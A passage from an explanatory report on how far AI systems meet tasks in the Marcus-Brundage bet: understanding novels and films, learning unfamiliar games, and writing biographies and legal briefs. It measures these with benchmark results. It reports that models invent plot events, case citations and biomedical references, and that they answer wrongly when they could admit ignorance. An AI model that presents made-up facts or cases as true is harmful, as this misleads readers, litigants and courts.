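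Results from a different test suggest that models improved quickly after 2024. Fiction.LiveBench has 36 questions about 30 stories from a website for creative writers. Epoch AI explains that a model has to keep track of what the characters know and the order of events, and infer things the story doesn't state. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 got every question right with texts of about 96,000 words, roughly the length of a novel, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark*. The Decoder later reported that o3's accuracy fell sharply at one and a half times that length, while a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 90%.

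A perfect score on 36 questions is impressive, but a model that is wrong 8% of the time would still get one about once in twenty attempts. The stories are also on the web, so some may have been in the training data. *SagaScale* (2026) reports similar results for complete novels, and its English texts average over 250,000 tokens (a token is a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long). Most of the twelve models struggled at that length, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. The questions came from sources such as Wikipedia pages about the novels, so the models could again have relied on memory.

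### Films: watching or reading the dialogue

Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?*, applied the paired-claim design to 53 full-length films. Their benchmark, Movie Facts and Fibs, has 868 pairs of claims about events that matter enough to the story for a viewer to remember them. People who answered from memory after watching a film once got 84.1% of the pairs right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, got 63.8% from subtitles and still frames. The researchers had favoured films with few online reviews, but Gemini still got 45.4% from the title and year alone, so the subtitles and frames added only 18.4 percentage points.

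Bamman and colleagues ran a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, on the 628 questions left after their memory check. It got 61.1% when it processed the full video with sound. Human experts, who could rewatch scenes, got 82.0% on a sample of questions from ten films.

| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Pro, pairs right (Zaranis and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Flash, questions right (Bamman and colleagues) |
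| --- | --- | --- |
| No film | 45.4% | 26.6% |
| Dialogue only | 58.9% | 48.1% |
| Still frames only | 37.9% | 39.3% |
| Still frames and subtitles | 63.8% | – |
| Full video with sound | – | 61.1% |
| *People, for comparison* | 84.1% | 82.0% |
| *Guessing* | 25% | 25% |

The columns use different questions and scoring, so scores are mainly comparable within a column. In the 2025 test, adding pictures to the subtitles raised Gemini's score by just five points. Gemini seems to have had trouble finding the right moment in a long film. The researchers had marked the scene containing the answer for some claims, and when they gave Gemini only frames from that scene, its score on those claims rose from 59.4% to 74.0%. In the 2026 test, full video with sound scored 13 points higher than dialogue alone, so by then at least one model was getting substantial information from the video beyond the dialogue.

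Both tests probably understate what AI can do now. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, and Gemini 3 Flash is a small, fast model that was not Google's best even when the researchers used it. But the films in the 2026 test come from an era when Hollywood studios worked hard to make their plots easy to follow. A recent thriller that hides its twist for two hours might well be harder.

The largest test on recent films, *CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026), gave nine models only the subtitles of 1,012 films released between 1977 and 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.10 out of 5 for stating a film's premise but 3.40 for writing a full synopsis. Another OpenAI model graded each answer by comparing it with a reference text. A premise is roughly what a streaming service puts under the title, and a model can often get it from the first half-hour. To write a synopsis, the model has to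 work out which events mattered and what caused them, using subtitles that don't identify the speakers.

### Jokes, motives and inventions

There is almost no evidence on whether AI knows when to laugh. Neither the eight question categories used by Bamman and colleagues nor the four used by Zaranis and colleagues include humour. The comments on Manifold's market *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* contain one small example, a joke about a man who walks past a mental hospital every day and hears the patients behind the fence chanting "10, 10, 10". He looks through a hole, a stick pokes him in the eye, and the chant changes to "11, 11, 11". An early version of ChatGPT treated the numbers as having no particular meaning. In early 2025 a user posted an answer from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that correctly described the chant as a count of the patients' victims.

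That is an improvement, but the joke may have been in R1's training data, and the user who first posted it had asked for "the twist", a hint that a cinema audience doesn't get. A better test would record where an audience laughs at a new comedy and require the system to mark those moments without hearing the audience. The system would also have to leave the other lines unmarked, because otherwise it could catch every joke by marking every line.

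There is more evidence on unstated motives, most of it from older models. In one NoCha novel, a publisher apologises to the narrator because he thinks one of his authors has given the narrator a bad review. The book strongly implies this reason, but GPT-4o rejected it because the text didn't directly connect the apology to the review. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wouldn't accept that a ghost was benevolent because the text never says so, although the ghost protects the heroine and plays music to cheer her up. People routinely make such inferences when they read. Zaranis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did well when a film showed something plainly and failed more often when the model had to infer a character's intentions. High scores on Fiction.LiveBench suggest that models have since got better at this, but those scores combine questions about motives with questions about chronology.

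Invented plot points look like the most serious problem. In the subtitle test by Nayeem and colleagues, 79.7% of synopses left out a major event and 71.1% made one up. Those figures appear to cover all nine models, some much weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that has only the dialogue also has to guess what happens when nobody is talking, so we expect fewer inventions from one that can see the film. Even so, 71.1% is far above the bet's standard, which allows no inventions.

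True-or-false tests can miss invented details. GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about the thriller *Safe and Sound*, but it supported its answer with a quotation about one character choking another. Neither the quotation nor the choking is in the book. When Karpinska and two co-authors checked 69 of GPT-4o's explanations for correct answers about books they had read, they found errors in 15. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) reports that a model detected over 50% more plot holes in short-story summaries written by other language models than in the stories themselves. Not all of these were inventions, because a summary can create a plot hole by leaving out an explanation.

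Avoiding spoilers is a different skill, because the system has to know the ending and leave it out. The synopses in the subtitle test were supposed to include the ending, so that test didn't measure this skill. A judge could borrow a method from *MeReader* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for e-books. Each of its spoiler tests lists "forbidden facts" that the assistant must not reveal until the reader has reached a certain point. For a film summary, the list would contain the twists and the ending.

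### Benzon's objection

William Benzon, who trained as a literary critic, thought both tasks were badly under-specified when Marcus offered them to Musk in 2022. Marcus had said the key would be going "beyond the literal text". Benzon replied that getting the literal text right, and saying where it stops, are both harder than Marcus supposed. He had read reviews in which professional critics got the events of a film wrong, perhaps because they had seen it only once. Many Wikipedia plot summaries have mistakes too. It isn't obvious that a machine should fail for making the same mistakes.

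Benzon tried writing some questions about *Jaws*. One asked how many people the shark kills. His answer was five, but one of them, a fisherman, dies off screen, and we learn of it only from his sunken boat and his body. Benzon had needed to check this himself, so he would also accept four. He was stricter about why the mayor won't close the beaches, because the film makes it clear that the town depends on summer tourists. He also asked why Quint hunts sharks. Sharks nearly killed Quint after his navy ship sank, but that could just as easily have kept him away from the sea, so Benzon wanted to hear people's answers before deciding which to accept.

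Benzon's own answers illustrate the difficulty. He had recently written about *Jaws*, yet he repeatedly calls its shark expert, Hooper, "Cooper".

The later tests partly support him. Human viewers missed 16% of the pairs in one film test and 18% of the questions in the other, and Bamman and colleagues attributed some of the errors to questions with more than one defensible answer. But NoCha's readers agreed with the official answers 97% of the time, so people can write clear questions about a long story, though a question everyone answers the same way is less likely to be about anything subtle. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argued in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* that before writing the questions, designers should decide what a reader ought to grasp. For the bet, that would mean deciding how many marks to give for events, motives and humour.

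Benzon also suggested a procedure in which three to five experts would choose the work, write about 20 questions and agree on a range of acceptable answers. They would try the questions on ordinary people and give the judges a record of the replies, but the AI teams would not see the questions in advance. The judges would also need to allow for open-ended conversation. The plan is good, but Benzon's willingness to use classics such as *Treasure Island* is a large flaw, because any language model will have been trained on many texts about them.

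A workable protocol would combine his plan with the controls from the research. The work has to be new and the system has to be offline. For films, the judges should ask the system the questions with no film and with dialogue only, and drop those it can answer without watching. They should mark free-form answers. *MovieRecapsQA* (Shaar, 2026) scores each one from 0 to 5 for relevance and for factuality. Someone also has to check every statement in the summary against the film.

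Twenty questions about one film are too few. Suppose the pass mark is 18. A system that is right 90% of the time would fail about one test in three, while a system that is right 75% of the time would pass about one in eleven. With 100 questions spread over five films and a pass mark of 85, the better system would fail about 4% of the time and the worse one would pass about 1% of the time. (This assumes that the answers are independent, which is only roughly true of questions about the same film.)

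### How a judge could rule today

A judge could settle the novel task in a week or two. The person who will decide the Manifold market plans to take a novel published after the model's training, put the full text in the prompt and ask questions about it. In spring 2025, traders on that market gave a 96% chance that some AI would pass by 2029. A pass looks more likely than not for a mainstream novel of ordinary length, since models from 2025 could already answer nearly all the questions about texts that long. But a careful judge would want to see how current models do on novels from 2026, with questions about motives marked separately and explanations checked for invented details. NoCha's team could supply most of this by rerunning its private claims and adding some new books.

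The film task is further from a pass. The best published score for a model that watched whole films with sound is about 20 points below the human score, models often invent events when they summarise, and it isn't known whether they can tell when to laugh. On this record, a judge would say that AI hasn't shown it can do the task. No one has yet tested one of the strongest current models by having it watch several new releases with sound and marking its summaries and sense of humour as well as its answers. Since the bet counts what AI could do on a budget of about $1 million, the judges might have to run that test themselves. It needn't take long, because Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions on all 61 Hollywood films in about 37 hours.

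## Learning an unfamiliar video game

The fourth task in the Marcus-Brundage bet is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and then to solve original puzzles in it. Most people play a new game badly at first and improve as they learn what the buttons do and what kills their character. The task therefore tests how quickly a system improves, which most benchmarks don't measure.

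Language models are poorly suited to learning a new game as they play. What a model learned in training is stored in its weights, numbers that normally stay fixed while people use it. Anything it learns during a game has to fit in its context, the text and images it can consider at once. When a long game fills the context, the surrounding software usually replaces older material with a summary, a step called compaction. Many systems can also write notes. If the fact that a door needs a key is missing from both the summary and the notes, the model may spend the next hour trying to open the door without one.

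### Memorised walkthroughs and helpful software

A model can play a famous game well without learning anything, because the web is full of step-by-step guides to it. Anthropic presented its Claude Fable 5 model as able to play Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone. In *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze repeated the start of the run and read the model's reasoning. Fable won its first badge, but 141 turns before the game provided "Oak's Parcel", an item the player must fetch, the model had already written down the item's name, where to go and whom to talk to. Later it recognised an opponent as the boy from Route 3 with the famous line about shorts, and tried to recall his team.

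The software around a model, called a scaffold or harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions, and can also do some of the learning for it. In October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cleared the orcs' starting zone in World of Warcraft in 40 minutes without dying. It did not see the game, but worked from the server's network data and files of quest information (Downing, 2026, *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*). A new player has to find the quests by walking around.

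Even a general-purpose scaffold can make a large difference. The programmer Simon Willison noted that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with unexplained rules, Astra scored 62.7% with the default scaffold and 99.9% with an OpenAI scaffold that preserved its earlier reasoning. Allowing that help in a test seems fair, since people can remember their own reasoning too. A scaffold written for one game is different, because it contains its programmer's knowledge of that game. Nobody could prepare one for "almost any new game" without knowing which games the judges would choose.

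### Pokémon and the ten-year-old

Pokémon became an informal test of language models through Claude Plays Pokémon, which Anthropic employee David Hershey began as a side project in 2024. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reports that early on, it was a big deal when Claude got out of the hero's house and found Professor Oak.

In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted, with about 80% confidence, that by the end of the year AI would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. The system was not allowed special training for the game or a scaffold that gave more help than the one in Claude Plays Pokémon. In an August post for Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra judged that the prediction had already come true. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. Claude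 Fable finished FireRed, a remake of the same game, in about 50 hours in June.

Opus 4.7 needed months of continuous play, far longer than a child would. Fable took 50 hours, which Cotra thinks is not very far from what a typical ten-year-old would take.

Opus 4.7 looks better when its play is measured in steps rather than time. A child who pressed one button a second would make 112,000 presses in 31 hours, a reasonable time for finishing the game. If each step was about one press, the model may have taken months mainly because it reasoned for so long between presses. But scaffolds often let a model send several presses in one step. If this one did, the model's play was less efficient than the step count implies.

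Cotra thinks the fairest comparison is the amount of computation each player needs to reach the same standard. Cotra puts a child's brain at roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second and a frontier model at perhaps $4 \times 10^{11}$ per token. Over 50 hours, the child's brain would perform

$$50 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} = 1.8 \times 10^{20}$$

operations, enough for the model to process 450 million tokens. To use that many in 50 hours, Fable would have had to process 2,500 tokens every second. It probably used far fewer, unless its scaffold made it reprocess its whole history at every step, so Cotra concluded that Claude was significantly more efficient at learning the game. The estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

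The result reverses if we count what each player learned beforehand. On the same estimate, a ten-year-old's brain has performed about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations since birth. Training a frontier model probably takes more than $10^{26}$, or over 300 times as many, and the training data include Pokémon guides.

Elapsed time matters most for the bet, because the task is defined in terms of "minutes or hours". Computation during play is a better measure of how efficiently a system learns, but only if the game is new to both players. Both Claude models already knew about Pokémon, so these runs show that AI can now carry out a very long task, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it can learn one.

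### Slay the Spire

Slay the Spire is harder to memorise. The player climbs a tower, fighting enemies with a deck of cards and adding cards along the way, and starts again from the bottom after dying. The cards on offer, the enemies and the routes vary from run to run, so no walkthrough can list the right moves, though a guide can give good general advice.

Cotra gave only a 20% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI with a general scaffold and a similar amount of practice would win as often at Slay the Spire 2 as a top player with 50 hours of experience. The best evidence Cotra cited in August came from Agentic STS, a project whose agents used a scaffold highly optimised for the game. They won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and 0 of 21 runs two levels up. *EVOHARNESS* describes another scaffold for the same game, with tools for looking up game facts, a memory that can carry over between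 runs and a set of reusable skills. The system can learn because the scaffold changes with experience, although the model inside it stays the same.

The two extra levels seem to make the game only slightly harder. Untapped.gg's *Slay the Spire 2 Ascensions Guide* explains that the first makes powerful "elite" enemies appear more often, and the second reduces some healing to 80% of the player's missing health. The samples are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop in wins. Six wins in ten are compatible with a true win rate between about 26% and 88%, while no wins in 21 suggest a rate below about 16%. The agents were probably winning only narrowly at the lowest level.

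These figures went out of date quickly. On SpireClimb, a benchmark based on Slay the Spire and its sequel, frontier models were winning over 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest by October, according to Epoch AI's summary of researcher Benjamin Ou's reports. Months earlier, frontier models could barely beat the first game.

That is fast progress from one model to the next, which is different from an agent improving between its first run and its fiftieth. The sequel is also only partly new. ndwang (2026), who tried Claude on it soon after its release in March 2026, noted in *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* that it keeps the original's core loop. A game also doesn't stay new for long. By October, players had been discussing the sequel online for seven months, and a recent model could have trained on some of those discussions.

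### Practising an obscure board game

Epoch AI designed EBR-bench to measure improvement during play directly. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) explains that the game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it, and that it consists almost entirely of cards, so poor visual perception is unlikely to explain failure. A person takes two to four hours to play the opening section that the test uses, and may need dozens of attempts to master the full game.

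The models got the rulebook, a card database and a map, and played the section 10 or 30 times. Only the last fifth of the attempts counted, so the models could use the rest to experiment and take notes. There were 21 objectives to find and complete, and an experienced human player had completed 20 of them. In July 2026 the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat across 30 attempts. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those of a year before, but only because they started higher.

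Most of their trouble came from fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out, so a careless player also has less time to do anything useful.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random moves | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

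The models also experimented very little. Players build a 24-card deck before each attempt, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst, but the models kept returning to a few of the 32 basic types. When Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide written by an experienced player, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later, more detailed guide helped more.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* (2026) reports a learning score, which is a model's better score in the last two of ten attempts minus its better score when it gets only two attempts. In July the learning scores were zero or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three.

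Those gains are real but modest, and the details of the scaffold can matter as much. Changing only when the software summarised earlier play raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points (nearly three objectives) and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 points. Generality Labs, which audited the test for Epoch AI, thought the test's arrangements for notes and summaries held the models back. Epoch AI kept most of them because it wanted to measure how well a model organises its own notes.

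GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Earlier models had used the card but had not exploited its full power. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it let players bypass much of what the test was meant to measure, such as managing fatigue. The ban makes sense for a benchmark of many skills, but finding an overpowered card is a large part of getting good at a card game, and the best of the human players Epoch AI recruited had used the same trick. A judge in the bet should count the trick in the system's favour, as long as the system found it by playing.

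Thirteen people completed the human version of the test, under conditions as close to the models' as Epoch AI could manage, and the best achieved all 21 objectives. Since Astra's release, frontier models have averaged above the median person and have occasionally matched the top players. This is good evidence that AI can learn the basics of an unfamiliar game when it has a rulebook and plenty of time to think, but many video games provide neither.

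*EdgeBench* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of learning over the same period. Each of its 134 tasks takes an agent at least 12 hours, and it reports that learning speed roughly doubles every three months with successive generations of models. However, its tasks give rich feedback, while a player of Earthborne Rangers has to work out which decisions caused a bad day. The tasks also range from games to mathematics and software, so the overall trend may not hold for games.

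### Games that move in real time

In September 2026 Astra finished Portal, a puzzle game in which the player moves through linked holes in walls and floors. An enthusiast who posts as CozyBlaze set up the run with software that paused the game while the model was thinking. Astra received screenshots and its character's position, then sent a sequence of moves. The run took 3,336 tool calls and would have cost $571 at OpenAI's listed prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. It lasted under 2 hours on the game's clock and 23 hours 38 minutes in real time, according to K.K. (2026), *AIモデル「GPT-6 Astra」が『Portal』をゲーム内時間2時間足らずで攻略*.

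Portal came out in 2007 and has many walkthroughs, so the run doesn't show that Astra could solve original puzzles. But it shows how much pausing matters. A game that pauses while the player thinks is close to a board game, and most action games would be much easier played this way.

*Lumine 2* (2026), published on 1 December, describes an agent that plays without pauses, seeing only the screen and controlling only the keyboard and mouse. Its developers trained it on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games. Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, reports that the agent finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours, compared with about 27.3 for an average player. The agent had trained on that game, but it also finished the story of the game's expansion, Phantom Liberty, which it had never seen.

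The results on unseen games are closer to the task in the bet. Of the 35 games in the evaluation, 14 were absent from the training data. One was Phantom Blade Zero, a fast action game with a release date of 29 October 2026, according to 4Gamer's *「Phantom Blade Zero」はハイスピードアクションをRPGの土台に載せた“ピラミッド構造* (2026). Lumine 2 made hours of meaningful progress in it. Faisal notes that the published material gives no success rates or retry counts for individual games. Kaneko (2026) reports in *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる* that performance varies a lot between games and that the agent can be rather clumsy.

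Much of this success probably comes from what games have in common. Someone who has played many action games knows that a red bar shows health and a glowing marker shows where to go. People benefit from this knowledge too, so relying on it shouldn't disqualify a machine. But Lumine 2's memory covers only the last 24 seconds in detail and several minutes in less detail. By the second hour, it may have lost an unusual rule it discovered in the first. *Lumine 2* names memory and learning from context as the main remaining weaknesses, ahead of controlling the character.

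An agent can also learn by retraining. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its agent SIMA 2 could practise alone in new games, and that the developers could use its experience to train the next version. The bet has no rule about where the learning happens, so a system could qualify by retraining itself in an afternoon, but not if it needed weeks of practice on each game.

Agents that read a game's internal data have an easier job. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) presents Buddy, one such agent, which developers can assemble from existing parts and use even on unreleased games. Buddy works mainly from data that players can't see, and it is less suitable than the original Lumine for testing combat that depends on fast reactions.

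### How a judge could rule on "almost any new game"

The judges would first have to choose the games. Drawing them at random from the previous month's releases would keep AI developers from preparing for particular ones. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) traces the idea of testing programs on unfamiliar games to General Game Playing, a 2005 framework in which programs had to play under formal rules they hadn't seen before. A random draw from today's releases would add games without stated rules, and would include strategy and action games in rough proportion to how many of each are made.

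A few adults who don't know the games could play each one for three hours to set the pass mark. The AI system would get the same three hours in real time, with the screen, sound and ordinary controls, but no web access or hidden game data. To check that it was learning, the judges could use Epoch AI's method and compare the AI system's play at the end with that of a fresh copy without notes. The makers of some of the games could build a few new levels for the original puzzles.

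Fan-made games would be a useful addition. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze chose one for a second test of Fable: a Pokémon game from January 2026 in which the player joins the villains. A model that has memorized FireRed still has to work out where to go in the new game. If it does much worse there than in FireRed, the gap suggests how much memory was helping it in FireRed.

On current evidence, a judge should say that AI has not yet shown it can do this task. It can probably learn the basics of most new turn-based games, especially those with written rules. Lumine 2 makes progress in unfamiliar action games, but nobody has shown that it masters them within a few hours or solves original puzzles in them. Astra seems much better at reasoning about puzzles, but it took almost a day to get through two hours of Portal. The task covers almost any game, so a system would need to be able to both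 play action games and reason about puzzles.

The bet's budget might be enough to combine a slow model that studies the game and writes down its rules with a fast one that works the controls. Ten weeks of a person's work is a fair amount of time to connect the two. Running the test would cost little by comparison. At the price of the Portal run, a hundred games would cost about $57,000. But passing information between a slow planner and a fast player is difficult, and a plan for dodging an attack is useless if it arrives after the attack has landed. The judges would therefore need to see the combined system play before giving Brundage the point.

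## Writing biographies and legal briefs without inventing facts

The bet's third task is to write short biographies and obituaries to New York Times standard without obvious hallucinations, and its fifth is to write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact with no basis in its sources or in reality. Most of the film summaries discussed earlier contained an invented event, even though the models had the dialogue to work from. For a biography or legal brief, the writer also has to find the facts.

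Both tasks therefore test whether a system can distinguish facts it has learned from claims that only sound right. Writing well doesn't help with this, and it makes mistakes harder to spot. A US case citation gives the name of the case, then the volume, series and page where the decision appears. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The citation looks valid, but the decision at that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Similarly, when writing an obituary, a model with no information about where an architect studied can name a plausible school, and the sentence will read as well as a true one.

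### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model invents 1% of its citations and its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one invented case is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 0.18$$

so about 18% of its briefs would fail. To have an even chance of writing 20 such briefs in a row without an invented case, the model could invent only about one citation in 580.

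Real mistakes probably cluster, because a model that knows little about an area of law is likely to invent several cases in the same brief. For a given error rate, more briefs will therefore have no mistakes than if mistakes were independent.

A biography contains many more claims than a brief has citations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 0.8% of its claims wrong in the company's own tests, but 5.8% of its responses contained a major error, according to AIgazine. At an error rate of 0.8% per claim, an obituary with 100 claims would have a 55% chance of containing at least one mistake. Many of those mistakes would be small, such as a wrong year, and the bet rules out only "obvious" hallucinations.

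### Checking a biography claim by claim

The standard way to measure a biography's accuracy comes from Min and colleagues' *FActScore* (2023). They asked a model for a biography of a person with a Wikipedia page, then broke the text into the smallest claims they could. For example, "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" makes one claim about her birthplace and another about her prizes. People then checked each claim against Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of relevant claims that Wikipedia supports.

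InstructGPT scored 42.5 and ChatGPT 58.3. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5. Searching helped, but more than a quarter of PerplexityAI's claims still had no support. These systems are now very old, so the method is more useful today than the scores.

It has some weaknesses that matter for the bet. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains, the score measures only precision, so a biography can leave out everything important and still get full marks. Repeating a correct claim can also raise the score. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes an answer about Jessie Mae Brown Beavers that produced the claims that she was "a community leader" and "an community leader", which the checking software counted as two separate correct facts. One training method in that study, FAITH, kept the highest precision when the researchers checked claims against Wikipedia,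 but its biographies contained very few claims.

The choice of source also makes a large difference. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the biographical claims that a web search supported, so a checker who relied on Wikipedia alone would mark many true statements as unsupported. This would be especially unfair in a test of obituaries, which often contain facts missing from encyclopaedias.

The subject of a biography can catch mistakes that a stranger would miss. The researcher Martin Monperrus asks models about himself and counts the false statements. GPT-5.1 made two in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 made none in February 2026. Qwen3, a Chinese model, replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus accepts that this is true, but it isn't a biography. One person's results can't rank the models, but they show that some could already write a short, error-free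 account of a little-known person.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models answer wrongly when they would do better to admit ignorance. Its AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, on subjects that include law, health and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

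$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partly correct}+\text{not attempted}}$$

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is not the share of a model's answers that are false. A model that gets 80 out of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10 has a hallucination rate of 50%. A model that gets 20 right, gets 16 wrong and declines 64 has a rate of only 20%, although it gave more false answers.

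In late 2026, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably declines most of the questions, had the third lowest, 8%.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, 79%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Fable also had the best net score, 67, on a scale where wrong answers cancel out right ones. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable got about 12% wrong and declined or got partly right the other 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be 12/21, so even the model with the most correct answers gave a false answer to about 57% of the questions it didn't get right. The Gemini results suggest that this is avoidable in frontier models.

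Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed the usual way of marking tests for this habit. If a wrong answer loses no points, a model should always guess, even with a 5% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A biographer should require even more confidence, since leaving out the name of someone's primary school does almost no harm and getting it wrong can ruin the piece.

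Hallucination rates from different tests aren't comparable. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra's rate at 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's announcement that it gave a rate of 4.2% on the day Astra came out, then 2% a few hours later. Astra's 51% also isn't directly comparable with the later figures for Gemini and Claude, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from its test in October.

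AA-Omniscience also tests recall, while a system in the bet could look things up. The benchmark's results indicate how much a model needs to check, but not how many errors would remain in an obituary after the model had checked its facts.

### Invented cases in court

Invented citations became notorious in 2023, when a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

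The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, and largely credits better models and tools for the decline. That may be right, but the recent figures will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions from those months. The database had 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Adding the 2026 cases gives 2,102, so about 230 of the current total appear to be decisions from before 2026 that Charlotin found later.

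This count can't give a failure rate without the number of briefs written with AI. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million US court cases since January 2023, or one in 42,000, but most of those 40 million presumably involved no brief written by AI. A total of 1,000 bad filings would be a 10% failure rate if there were 10,000 AI-assisted briefs, but 0.1% if there were a million.

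The number of failures is also uncertain. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, includes only decisions in which a court addressed the problem, so it omits every invention that no one noticed. It also omits those that a lawyer removed before filing, which a test of the AI system alone would count. The users matter as much as the models. In October, 885 of the US entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. People without a lawyer often have no access to a commercial legal database and may not know that a chatbot can make up a case.

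### A controlled test of legal drafting

Liu and colleagues avoided these problems by giving the same 92 drafting requests to eight models, each of which had once been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers looked up in two legal databases. They counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist or its name belonged to a different case.

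| Model | Citations invented | Briefs with at least one, if each has 20 citations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 6.57% | 74% |

The last column assumes independent errors, as before. Surprisingly, GPT-5.1 did worse than a model released more than a year earlier. The obscurity of the cases it cited doesn't seem to explain this. Newer models cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5, which mostly cited landmark cases, but the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases of all.

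GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and free users never had the strongest models. Evidence from medicine suggests that the problem has continued. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that the five models released in 2026 fabricated references in 35.3% of their responses. Across all 26 models, the rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. The models declined to answer only 1.7% of the time, so they rarely admitted that they didn't know a suitable paper.

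### Does a citation checker make the task too easy?

A program could look up every citation in a draft and delete the ones that don't exist. The draft would then meet the bet's condition about invented cases, but looking up citations takes no more understanding than checking spelling. On this view, the developers would have removed the symptom Marcus cared about without fixing the underlying weakness.

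People check their sources too. Lawyers have used commercial services for decades to find out whether a court has overturned a decision, and this doesn't suggest that they understand the law any less. Banning such tools would turn the task into a memory test, which makes little sense if the concern is that machines rely too much on memory.

Both sides have a point because they are talking about different mistakes. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that a lookup shows whether a case exists, but checking whether it supports the point requires careful reading. Liu and colleagues tested this difference by planting errors in excerpts from old briefs and having GPT-5 look for them with access to legal databases and the web. The results by type of error come from their article and Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically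 verifying citations?*.

| Planted error | Share GPT-5 caught |
| --- | --- |
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the point | 84.0% |
| The quotation is slightly wrong | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The page number problems were mostly due to limited access, since free databases often lack page numbers. Fewer than half of GPT-5's warnings were correct, so deleting everything the checker flagged would remove many good authorities. The checker also found more than ten citation mistakes by human lawyers in the original briefs, which were written long before ChatGPT.

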